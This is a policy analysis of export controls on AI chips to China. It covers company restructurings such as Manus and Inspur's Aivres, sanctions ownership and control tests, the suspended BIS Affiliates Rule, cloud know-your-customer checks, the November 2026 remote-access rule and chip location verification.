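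Meta, Facebook's owner, bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion. China opened an investigation almost at once and blocked the deal in the spring of 2026 on national security grounds. From the start of June, Meta kept Manus staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus's early investors, including the Chinese company Tencent, then planned to buy it back for about $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) adds that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. On 11 August, Manus told users that it was becoming independent again.

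Singapore registration thus made Manus easier to sell to an American buyer but didn't free it from Beijing. China's power over the sale probably came from the founders, investors and technology that still had ties there. The United States has also begun to consider more than where a company is registered. A November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad applies to customers if they or their ultimate parent have headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). A Chinese developer can't avoid that rule by opening a Singapore subsidiary. It might avoid it by moving its real headquarters abroad if it has no Chinese parent, though officials would have to decide what counts as a real headquarters.

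### Brokers, founders and employees

Someone has to register each new company, open its bank account and find it a supplier. As with North Korea's shell companies, the same few people may do this each time, because few people in the chip trade probably have both a supplier's trust and a buyer in China.

A listing alone may do little to stop a person like Viktor Bout, a Russian arms dealer. The UN had sanctioned him over Liberia by 2004, and the US Treasury listed thirty companies linked to him in April 2005. He was still prepared to sell weapons in March 2008, when Thai police arrested him in Bangkok after an American sting operation. The sanctions may have lost him customers and banks, but it was his imprisonment that ended his arms dealing.

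The United States has started to prosecute people who divert AI chips. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a network that sent Nvidia chips to China. Alan Hsu, who ran a company in Texas, had pleaded guilty in October. Prosecutors said the scheme had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. When BIS agents stopped a shipment in Atlanta, Hsu switched to an intermediary near New York, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors also charged a former IBM engineer with organising work there that hid the chips' origin. The network lost time and goods in the seizure, but it could quickly replace a blocked route while its organisers were free.

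The prosecutions may deter people less than they could because American policy keeps changing. The Wire China (2026) notes that on the same day as Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China. Hsu's network had dealt in H200s. Selling them without a licence is still a crime, but a broker may reasonably guess that a chip banned today will be legal to sell in a year.

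Large firms can have the same problem among their own staff. Chen (2026) reports in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* that American authorities investigated executives and employees of Supermicro, a major US server maker, in the first half of 2026 over the alleged diversion of servers to China. Prosecutors in Taiwan detained people in a related case. A seller's checks on its customers won't stop a scheme run by its own managers.

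BIS can act more directly against individuals with a **denial order**, which bars a named person from taking part in exports of anything under the American rules and bars others from supplying that person. Unlike the Entity List, a denial order can name Americans. After a conviction for smuggling or illegal exports, an order can last up to ten years. BIS can also issue renewable temporary orders for 180 days to stop a violation it thinks is about to happen.

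A denial order can also cover related persons, meaning those connected to the target by ownership, control, a position of responsibility or other business ties. The regulation includes ties formed after the order, so a banned broker doesn't automatically escape it by starting a new company. BIS still has to find the company and show the connection, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to reply. The UN lists directors along with their firms for a similar purpose, but a denial order suits chip brokers better because it is aimed at their trade. The order works poorly against someone who stays in China and deals only with suppliers who ignore American law.

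### How much compute got through

No published figure shows how much compute any listed AI company has lost or kept. Reporters and investigators have instead counted sales and shipments through particular channels. The smallest totals below come from C4ADS (2026), which looked at trade and procurement records.

| Channel | Reported value | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres, exports to Southeast Asia | At least $5.6 billion, over $3 billion of it in Blackwell servers | April 2024 to February 2026 |
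| Megaspeed, purchases of Nvidia AI chips | Over $4.8 billion | From June 2024 |
| Hsu's network, completed and attempted exports | At least $160 million | October 2024 to May 2025 |
| 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 |
| Purchases of 56 chips by Chinese universities and institutes | $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 |

The rows should not be added together, because the first two may count some of the same servers. Senator Cotton (2025) wrote to the Commerce Department about a report that Megaspeed's chips had come through an Inspur subsidiary. The smuggling figures include only what investigators found, and covert trade is harder to find than trade that appears in a company's shipping records. But the gap between the figures is so wide that openly registered companies still appear to be a much bigger channel than the smuggling rings in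 the table.

If a Blackwell chip and its share of a server cost about $45,000, $3 billion would pay for roughly 65,000 chips, enough to train a large model. But the chips served many customers, and two of the biggest, ByteDance and Alibaba, were not the company BIS had listed. Inspur kept mainly its business as a supplier. The figures are better evidence of how well the American controls restrict China's AI industry than of what a listing did to one developer.

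Some listed developers also kept access to compute by renting it. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that SenseTime and iFlytek used Nvidia's A100 chips through a cloud company. The report shows that the two companies had access, but not whether they had as much compute as they would have had without the listings.

### What a company can't easily move

A company can get a new certificate of incorporation in days, but a data centre takes months or years to build and needs a site, a large power supply and the host government's permission. A Chinese developer that moves to Singapore will probably have to leave its data centres in China behind and rent or build new ones. Since November 2026, exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil unless the user is an American company that meets certain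 conditions.

A restructured company still has to buy the best chips from the same manufacturers. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed without waiting for a listing, and it could do the same to a successor whose managers it recognised. But Nvidia's checks are far from complete. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that at least two of its customers in California had Chinese owners. The government's checks have gaps too. Two senior Democrats said in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) that the Commerce Department approved chip sales to Chinese companies that had no physical presence at their listed addresses. Both are political opponents of the administration, but Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* also reports on an investigation that found empty offices.

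Large companies find it harder to move abroad than small ones. Manus was a start-up that could close its offices in China and keep its product, which people use over the internet. Huawei has around 200,000 employees, most of whom have families, homes and colleagues in China. SenseTime and iFlytek would have trouble keeping their Chinese government customers if they moved, because a police force that buys surveillance software may not want a foreign supplier.

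The need for the home government's consent may be the tightest limit on moving abroad. Sudan lost nothing when Musa Hilal crossed a border, but China would lose skilled staff, technology and tax revenue if a leading developer left. China undid the Manus sale, which showed other founders that moving to Singapore may not let them sell to an American company. Chinese companies can therefore reorganise much more freely inside China, or through affiliates that still serve Chinese customers, than they can move abroad. Inspur and Nettrix fit this pattern well.

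### When a reorganised company is still the same target

A new name or registered address should carry almost no weight in deciding whether a company is still the one that was listed. The most useful evidence is who benefits from restricted chips after the change. Aivres looks like the same target as its parent, Inspur, because it kept the staff and offices and, according to The New York Times, continued Inspur's business. Inspur's reported stake of only 33% does little to change that, because a company can also direct another through contracts and managers.

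Shared staff alone isn't enough reason to treat a new firm as part of a listed one. If BIS treated every firm founded by a former Sugon employee as Sugon, an engineer who disapproved of its military work would gain nothing by leaving to start a company. Nettrix should count as part of the same target because it manufactured for Sugon. A founder with the same job history who had cut that business tie would deserve different treatment.

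Honor is the strongest case for real change among the four. Huawei gave up the shares, the management and a large part of its revenue, which a company is unlikely to do just for appearances. Sugon's sale of its Suma stake looks much less convincing, because the buyer's legal representative came from Sugon's own senior management. But officials can't wait six years to see whether two firms compete. They could license a newly separated company to buy limited quantities of chips, then raise the limits if outside auditors confirm who uses them. Such checks would be slow and expensive, and an honest buyer would pay less for a business subject to them, but a permanent ban would remove the reason to separate.

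A company can also change its leadership and oversight while keeping its name and legal identity. In April 2018 BIS imposed a denial order on ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had to stop most of its operations within weeks. BIS lifted the order in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted American-appointed compliance monitors.

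ZTE could regain access by changing its conduct, because that was what BIS objected to. A Chinese AI developer has much less chance of doing this under controls based on nationality. Under the November 2026 rule, a company headquartered in China stays covered even if it changes its managers, customers or military contracts, unless BIS grants its supplier a licence. Moving the headquarters might help, but Beijing may not allow it. The rule can still limit compute, and it is harder to avoid by renaming a subsidiary, but it gives the developer almost no reason to change its conduct.

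## Ownership tests for reaching a listed company's affiliates

An ownership test lets a government restrict a listed company's subsidiaries without finding and naming each one. The US Treasury, the European Union and the United Kingdom all use such tests for financial sanctions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied one to the Entity List for six weeks in 2025, then suspended it under a trade deal with China. If the BIS test had existed in March 2023, it would probably have reached the Inspur subsidiaries that BIS named only two years later. It would still have missed Aivres, because the test covers only foreign companies and Inspur reportedly owns just 33% of Aivres.

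### The Treasury's 50% rule

OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, uses the term "blocked person" for anyone whose property Americans must freeze. Its *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014) treats a company as blocked if blocked persons own 50% or more of it, even if the company is not on any list itself. The rule includes holdings through other companies and adds together the holdings of different blocked persons. Before OFAC began adding holdings together in 2014, two blocked partners could easily avoid the rule by each keeping 49%.

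The rule applies to indirect holdings one link at a time. Suppose a listed firm, L, owns 60% of M, and M owns 50% of N. L's stake in M is over the 50% threshold, so M counts as blocked. All of M's stake in N then counts, which puts N at the threshold. L's economic share of N, meaning the part of N's profits that would reach L if M and N paid out everything they earned, is only 30% (60% × 50%). The rule still covers N, which makes sense because a majority owner can usually decide how M votes its whole stake. If there were a chain of five companies below L, each half-owned by the one above it, L's economic share of the last would be about 3%, and the rule would still cover it.

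If L then sells 11% of M and keeps 49%, M drops below the threshold and is no longer covered. N also drops below it, because M's stake in N no longer counts.

The rule can even miss a company whose profits go mostly to a listed owner. If L keeps 49% of M, M owns 60% of N, and L owns the other 40% of N directly, L's economic share of N is about 69%. But only the direct 40% counts, so N isn't blocked.

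Adding listed firms' stakes together can bring a company under the rule even if none of them could run it alone. If L and a second listed firm each own 25% of another company, P, their combined stake is 50% and the rule covers P.

### The European and British control tests

The EU also sets its ownership threshold at 50% or more and adds together listed owners' holdings. In an example from the Council of the EU (2024), two listed owners with stakes of 30% and 25% bring a company under the sanctions. The EU later added definitions of owning and controlling to its main asset-freeze regulation for Russia, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The EU's 19th Russia Sanctions Package*.

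The EU also covers companies that a listed owner controls without a majority of the shares. Signs of control include the power to appoint most of the board, a right to use the company's assets, and dominant influence in practice. Any one of these creates a presumption of control, which the company can rebut. The Council of the EU suggests looking more closely at an owner with 40% when every other shareholder has 10%, or at a former owner who can buy the company back on easy terms. It also warns about sales made close to a listing, including small ones that take the seller just under the ownership threshold.

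A company meets Britain's ownership test if a sanctions target holds more than 50% of its shares or votes, or has the right to appoint or remove most of its directors. Britain generally doesn't add different owners' stakes together, as Steptoe's *OFAC and OFSI Publish First Joint Sanctions Compliance Guide* explains. But its control test is very broad, since it covers any company where one could reasonably expect the target to get its way in the company's affairs if it chose to.

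HM Treasury's *Ownership and Control Test in UK Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2026) gives the example of a founder who transfers all his shares to three associates and resigns. An earlier deed still lets him replace most of the directors. He has never used that power, and the board seems to run the company without him, but British sanctions apply to the company because he could use it.

The table applies the three tests to the example. It assumes that L's sale of its 11% is genuine.

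| Company | US Treasury rule | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, when L owns 60% | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| N, when L owns 60% of M and M owns 50% of N | Covered | Covered | Only if L controls N |
| M, after L sells down to 49% | Not covered | Only if L still controls M | Only if L still controls M |
| N, after the same sale | Not covered | Only if L still controls M or N | Only if L controls N |
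| P, when two listed firms own 25% each | Covered | Covered | Only if one of them controls P |

A control test matters most after L has cut its stake in M to 49%. If hundreds of small investors hold the other 51%, L can probably still choose M's board, and Europe and Britain would keep restricting M. If a single independent buyer holds the 51% and runs M, no jurisdiction would restrict it.

In August 2026 the British government was still considering whether to lower the threshold to "50% or more" and to combine stakes, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). It would have to do both to cover P by ownership alone, since two stakes of 25% add up to exactly half.

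Even a simple ownership test handles a change of name well. Britain listed the cryptocurrency firm Huobi Global on 26 May 2026. Huobi had changed its name to HTX, and within a week of the listing the sanctions office confirmed that the HTX exchange was sanctioned because Huobi owns it, according to Mayer Brown's *UK Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026).

### Sales that change nothing

The United States has no separate control test for financial sanctions, but OFAC has moved towards one. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) says that property stays blocked if its owner has given it up only on paper. Warning signs include a price that makes no commercial sense, a buyer who is a relative or close associate, and a transfer just before or after a listing. One sanctioned drug-trafficking company kept operating under a new name with new nominal owners.

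Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire, passed a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, one for each of his young children, so on paper he no longer owned any of it. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and kept their money from moving through American banks. It added the foundations to its list only later. By the same reasoning, if L sold its 11% of M cheaply to a former executive the week before L was listed, OFAC could decide that M was still blocked.

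The law firm Davis Polk objects that this undermines a clear rule. Under the 2014 guidance, a company was not automatically blocked just because a blocked person could direct it. Companies now have to investigate warning signs that often have innocent explanations, and OFAC gives no examples of how to resolve one. Honest owners also sell around the time of a listing to protect the business. The criticism is fair, but a rule based only on percentages lets a target work out exactly how much to sell. OFAC does treat a sale at market price between unrelated parties as evidence of a real transfer.

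### The BIS Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, most Entity List entries did not cover a listed company's separate subsidiaries or even its own offices abroad. For example, a seller could supply the Malaysian sales office of a listed Chinese company unless the seller had information that the goods were meant for the company in China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed firms, counting indirect and combined stakes as the Treasury does. It also made the entries apply in every foreign country. If a company's listed owners are under different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to it. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and appeared in the Federal Register the next day.

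The rule had been in effect for 42 days when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it on 10 November 2025. The suspension was due to last a year. The White House had announced it on 1 November, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of Export Controls Affiliates Rule*. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* describes the suspension as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to license exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users.

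In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rule's suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce. The bureau changed only the date and left the public's comments on the rule for later rulemaking. In early December 2026 that date still stood, and the restrictions will return automatically without another extension. An extension of only two months suggests that Washington is using the rule as a bargaining chip.

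The suspension also gives listed companies fourteen months' warning. Saleh had to move his shares before the UN froze them, and OFAC doesn't recognise unauthorised transfers of blocked property that is in the United States or held by a US person. But the Entity List doesn't freeze assets, so L could cut its stake in M to 49% even after L is listed, at any time before the rule returns. BIS can still add M by name if it thinks the sale changed nothing.

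### What an unlisted subsidiary can buy meanwhile

During the suspension, a seller may supply a listed firm's separate subsidiary much as it would any other company in the same place, unless it knows the goods are for the listed parent. BIS also expects sellers to look into a buyer's links to listed firms, and Kharon, a company that sells ownership data, argues that these warning signs still matter. It cites Haucore, an Inspur subsidiary that in 2021 supplied a laser component to an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which was already on the Entity List. BIS later listed Haucore too. Kharon profits when exporters worry about ownership, but procurement records support its account of the sale.

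The suspension of the Affiliates Rule probably matters less for the most advanced AI chips than for other goods. The United States already restricts those chips for every buyer in China, and the headquarters test in its November 2026 rule covers unlisted companies too. The Affiliates Rule would make more difference for ordinary servers, components and software, which a listed parent often can't buy without a licence but its subsidiary can.

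BIS estimated how much paperwork the rule would create, but not how many companies it would cover. Its estimates for the separate parts of the rule add up to about 260 extra licence applications a year, 170 of them from the main change to the Entity List. Applications are a poor guide to the number of companies, because a seller that expects a refusal will usually drop the customer without applying. The number of companies is surely much larger. The Entity List has more than 3,200 entries. If each had an average of three unlisted subsidiaries, the rule would cover nearly 10,000 more companies. The figure of three is only an illustration, and the real average is hard to guess because many entries are already subsidiaries of other listed firms.

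### AI companies' own ownership bans

An AI company can apply an ownership test to its customers without waiting for a government to require one. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, did so in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in certain regions, including China, but Chinese companies could get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. Its new terms excluded any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost it revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

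Anthropic's ban is much broader than the Affiliates Rule in one respect, because the owner doesn't have to be on any list. A Singapore subsidiary of an ordinary Beijing software company loses access, just as a military supplier's subsidiary does. But a joint venture with exactly half its shares in Chinese hands does not meet Anthropic's ownership threshold, although the terms also refer more generally to control from unsupported regions.

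When OpenAI began blocking traffic to its developer service from China in July 2024, it relied on the user's location, a test that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary can easily pass. A ban based on ownership would also cover the subsidiary, but only if the AI company can find out who owns it. Unlike BIS, a private company can turn away a doubtful customer without publishing a rule or holding a vote of four agencies. If it is wrong, it loses only that customer's fees, but the customer has little chance to appeal.

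### Costs, hidden owners and other investors

Ownership tests make sellers do more work. Besides checking a buyer's name against a list, an exporter has to find out who owns the buyer, who owns those owners, and whether any of them are listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that this takes more time and money, but says exporters should already be doing it under the Treasury's rule and can buy the data from specialist firms. That is a reasonable answer for a bank or a large chip maker, but a small distributor of electronic parts may never have looked closely at the ownership of its Chinese customers.

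Control tests cost even more. Britain's sanctions office, OFSI, received 42 responses when it asked for evidence on its test. Its *Ownership and control* reports that costs rise when firms must decide with limited information. Firms pay for extra checks and outside lawyers, and they delay deals. HM Treasury suspects that some also refuse lawful customers, because they can be penalised for a breach they had no reason to suspect. These costs seem easier to justify for AI chips than for most goods. A supplier selling a billion dollars of servers to one buyer can afford to read that buyer's shareholder agreements, but a cloud company with thousands of small accounts can't do this for every customer.

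Hidden ownership is harder to deal with because many countries don't publish the owners of private companies. An exporter breaks the Affiliates Rule even if it didn't know that a listed firm half-owned the buyer, though BIS considers knowledge when it sets penalties. An exporter that knows a listed firm owns part of the buyer, but can't find out how much, must get a licence unless an exception applies. This gives the buyer a good reason to disclose its shareholders, but it doesn't help when a buyer hides its listed owner completely, as Saleh's companies did behind NWT Services.

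The tests also affect investors who have done nothing wrong. In the example, people with no connection to L hold 70% of the economic interest in N, but N faces the same restrictions as L. BIS lets an affiliate request an exclusion and expected about 35 requests a year. Because an exclusion changes the parent's entry, the agencies must approve it unanimously. The first version of the rule also had a temporary licence for some joint ventures with American and allied partners. The EU lets co-owners apply to separate their share of frozen property from the target's.

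Under the Affiliates Rule, N's other owner could free N more quickly by buying a single share from M, which would take M's stake below 50%. This would work whether the buyer is an innocent investor or a friend of L.

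## Cloud customer checks and controls on chips

A company can fall outside an ownership test when its owner sells a single share, but it still needs chips, which often belong to someone else. If they belong to a cloud provider, the provider could screen its customers much as banks do for an asset freeze. Cloud providers have done little screening so far, mainly because American export law didn't require it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power isn't an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows that exception considerably.

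Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent chips openly and on a large scale. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a Shanghai start-up, INF Tech, that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 of them. Both arrangements were legal. Chinese customers had also reserved much of the new capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

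### A customer check, step by step

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how cloud companies could check customers as banks do, an idea Microsoft had already suggested. The check would apply only to customers who buy enough compute to train a leading model, which in 2023 meant about as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed. A provider would therefore have to check very few of its customers, whereas a bank has to screen all of them.

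The provider first collects the company's registration papers and the names of its directors and senior managers. It also records each beneficial owner's birth date, nationality, home address and identity number. The customer has to say what the compute is for and, where relevant, who will sublet it.

Next, the provider verifies these details in official registers and compares the names with the Entity List and the Treasury's list. It also looks for warning signs that a name check would miss, such as log-ins from a country of concern, large data transfers to it, or money from an unclear source. It reports high-risk customers to the government and keeps records of whom it accepted and refused. It continues monitoring customers afterwards, because they can start small and buy more later.

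Egan and Heim opposed a ban on all Chinese customers. They wanted the government to deny large amounts of compute to companies on the Entity List, and to use customer checks to find out who else posed a risk. Their scheme would therefore have some of the list's weaknesses. For example, Nettrix would have passed a check of its name against the list for more than five years, though its links to China might have led to a report.

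The Commerce Department took up part of the idea in January 2024, when it proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty was based on President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The department doesn't appear to have finalized the rule.

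A legal duty might not have achieved much by itself. American banks had to report large cash transactions from 1972, but regulators didn't enforce this and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. Compliance has since become expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions worldwide spent $274 billion preventing financial crime in 2022. Cloud providers should be able to spend far less if they check only their largest customers.

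### What usage records show

A provider can spot a large training run without reading the customer's code or data. It bills by the hour for each chip, so it knows how many chips the customer used and for how long. To calculate the amount of compute, Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also account for the share of the chips' top speed that the customer used.

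Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that speed for 60 days. The total is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly what outside researchers estimate for training GPT-4. The provider can also get a clue to the customer's purpose from the order, because training a large model usually takes thousands of closely connected chips, while a company that only uses a model to answer users' requests can spread the work over many small groups.

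Providers can learn much less from their records about a customer's purpose. A provider can't tell from its bills whether a model will write advertisements or plan air strikes. Some providers also sell "confidential" computing, which technically prevents them from seeing the customer's data.

### Resellers and split orders

The check fails most easily when the provider's customer isn't the real user. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a YTL group data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In an arrangement like this, the data centre's owner may know only the intermediary. Saleh's companies used NWT Services in much the same way.

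A customer can also split its order. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, some customers started splitting their deposits. An AI developer could likewise rent from several providers under different company names and stay below the threshold at each. Providers could catch this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may limit what competitors can share.

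A developer loses more by splitting up chips than a depositor does by splitting up money. Ten deposits of $9,000 are worth as much as one of $90,000, but chips in ten separate buildings exchange data slowly, which makes them much less useful for a single training run.

### The rule of November 2026

The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will give "significant" compute, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. The requirement covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.

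A data centre that takes on such customers above the limit after delivery also needs a licence. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions".

"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would be about seven times the limit.

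This limit is on capacity at any moment, while Egan and Heim proposed one on total operations. A capacity limit is easier to apply, because the provider knows on the first day whether an order exceeds it. But a customer just below the limit can keep running and accumulate operations. At 40% of full speed, 750 H100s would do about 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a year, half the total in the example above. BIS counts linked data centres together, which makes it harder to build a large cluster out of small ones. However, a provider may not know that a customer has linked the provider's chips to those of another provider.

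This part of the rule depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, not on a list of names. It covers a Shenzhen start-up that BIS has never heard of, and a listed company gains nothing by changing its name. Megaspeed is on the Entity List but based in Singapore, so this part would cover compute rented to it only if its ultimate parent were in one of the named countries. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) had already applied the headquarters test to chip shipments, including those to Chinese companies' offices abroad.

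The rule still depends heavily on what exporters and data centres know. They must investigate whether anyone in the named countries owns or controls a customer, and Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS guidance forbids sellers from avoiding that information. But if a reseller conceals its client well enough, BIS may struggle to prove that the exporter knew.

An exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show shoppers or social media users, could cause more trouble. ByteDance and Alibaba both clearly need such systems, but many of the same chips can train a language model. The provider would have to know how its customer is using the chips, and its records are weakest on that point.

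The rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there. American companies and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries, and BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

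The rule doesn't seem to cover data centres inside the United States, since selling chips to them isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act would fill this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access directly. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects the bill to bring closer checks on cloud customers, but it was still before Congress in the summer of 2026. Until something like it passes, a Chinese developer that loses access to chips in Johor might try to rent them in Virginia. Tan thinks Chinese companies have mostly avoided this because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home.

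### Checking where the chips are

A chip is easier to identify than its buyer. The UN found that North Korea's ships were also easier to identify than their owners, because each ship kept one registration number through several changes of name and owner. Advanced AI chips contain unique cryptographic keys, which can be used to verify a chip's identity over a network.

Location verification uses this key. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Ordinary internet traffic is slower, so the test has to allow for some delay, which a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could exploit.

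Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is about a quarter of one per cent of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia's chips. They think this and the other methods in their paper could be working within about a year. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips but describes it as opt-in, and smugglers are unlikely to opt in. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would make location checks compulsory for exported chips, passed a House committee unanimously in March 2026.

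Inspectors can also visit, but visits are expensive and determined smugglers can prepare for them. In a 2026 case, American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had put out dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one smuggler had posed as a law firm's assistant. A cheaper method is to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to the nearest American embassy. If a tenth of a large stock is missing, a request for 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip.

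| Method | Rating by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a customer's business with its stated use | Low | A front company can have a plausible business |
| Thorough customer checks | Medium | Ownership data can be incomplete or old |
| Audits of compute supplied to each customer | Medium | Customers can spread work over several providers |
| Visits to data centres | High | Cost, and staged equipment |
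| Random return of chips | High | Needs a register of who owns each chip |
| Timing a chip's replies | High | No information until the chip is installed and online |

The ratings are based on the authors' judgement, not on tests. The three methods rated "high" only show where a chip is. A chip in Johor that trains a model for a company in Beijing is still at its declared location, so location checks work against smuggling but not against rental. To control rental, the government has to rely on customer checks and audits, which are both rated lower.

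BIS couldn't run most of this alone. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the agency for 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They would give much of the work to exporters and private auditors, but nobody accredits such auditors yet.

### Licensing by default

A list allows every sale that it doesn't forbid, so a new front company can buy until BIS finds it. Under licensing by default, nobody, including a new company, can buy until the government has approved the buyer or created an exception.

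The United States came close to adopting this worldwide. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes as a global licence requirement for advanced chips, with several exceptions. One exception allowed any recipient up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s. Ten front companies could have claimed ten allowances, so enforcing even this rule would have required knowing who was behind each buyer.

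For large buyers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already created a list of approved names. Its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* lets BIS approve trusted data centres in advance, and they must keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year. An approved operator has a reason to cooperate with inspectors because it can lose its place on the list.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it. The licence requirement for the five countries uses the same method on a much smaller scale. This seems a reasonable compromise if BIS has chosen the right countries, but resellers can move to a sixth country faster than BIS usually writes rules.

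### What losing rented compute does

The best evidence so far is a reported forecast by Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to compute abroad (The Business Times). If the interval depends only on training compute, doubling it implies that about half of Moonshot's compute is overseas. The sources are anonymous, and a company that hopes for a softer rule has some reason to exaggerate the damage.

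Moonshot was short of compute well before the rule. In July 2026 it stopped taking new subscribers for its Kimi K3 model because demand had outgrown its supply, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company was also looking for more Blackwell chips that month to train a much larger successor. A company with no spare chips at home can't easily replace the ones it rents abroad.

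Almost two years after its listing, Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, was training a model with about 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with its plans said the new rule could delay the release from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu had evidently kept access to compute despite the listing, and the rule now threatens that access. The model was already late because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. Meanwhile, Zhipu released a model a quarter of the size and said that a new design let it perform like larger models.

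The cost of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19, as one would expect if Chinese demand had been lost. Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace that demand. Other factors can also move prices in a month, and the deadline for existing contracts is still more than two months away. On the scale adapted from the UN research, a delay of some months would score 3.

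### Objections from industry and host countries

Data-centre operators object to the legal risk and to having to find out who controls each large customer. Morrison Foerster suggests that they may also need to keep Chinese customers' chips separate from everyone else's so that linked sites don't exceed the limit together. The firm also thinks some of BIS's statements about whether earlier rentals were legal could be challenged. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

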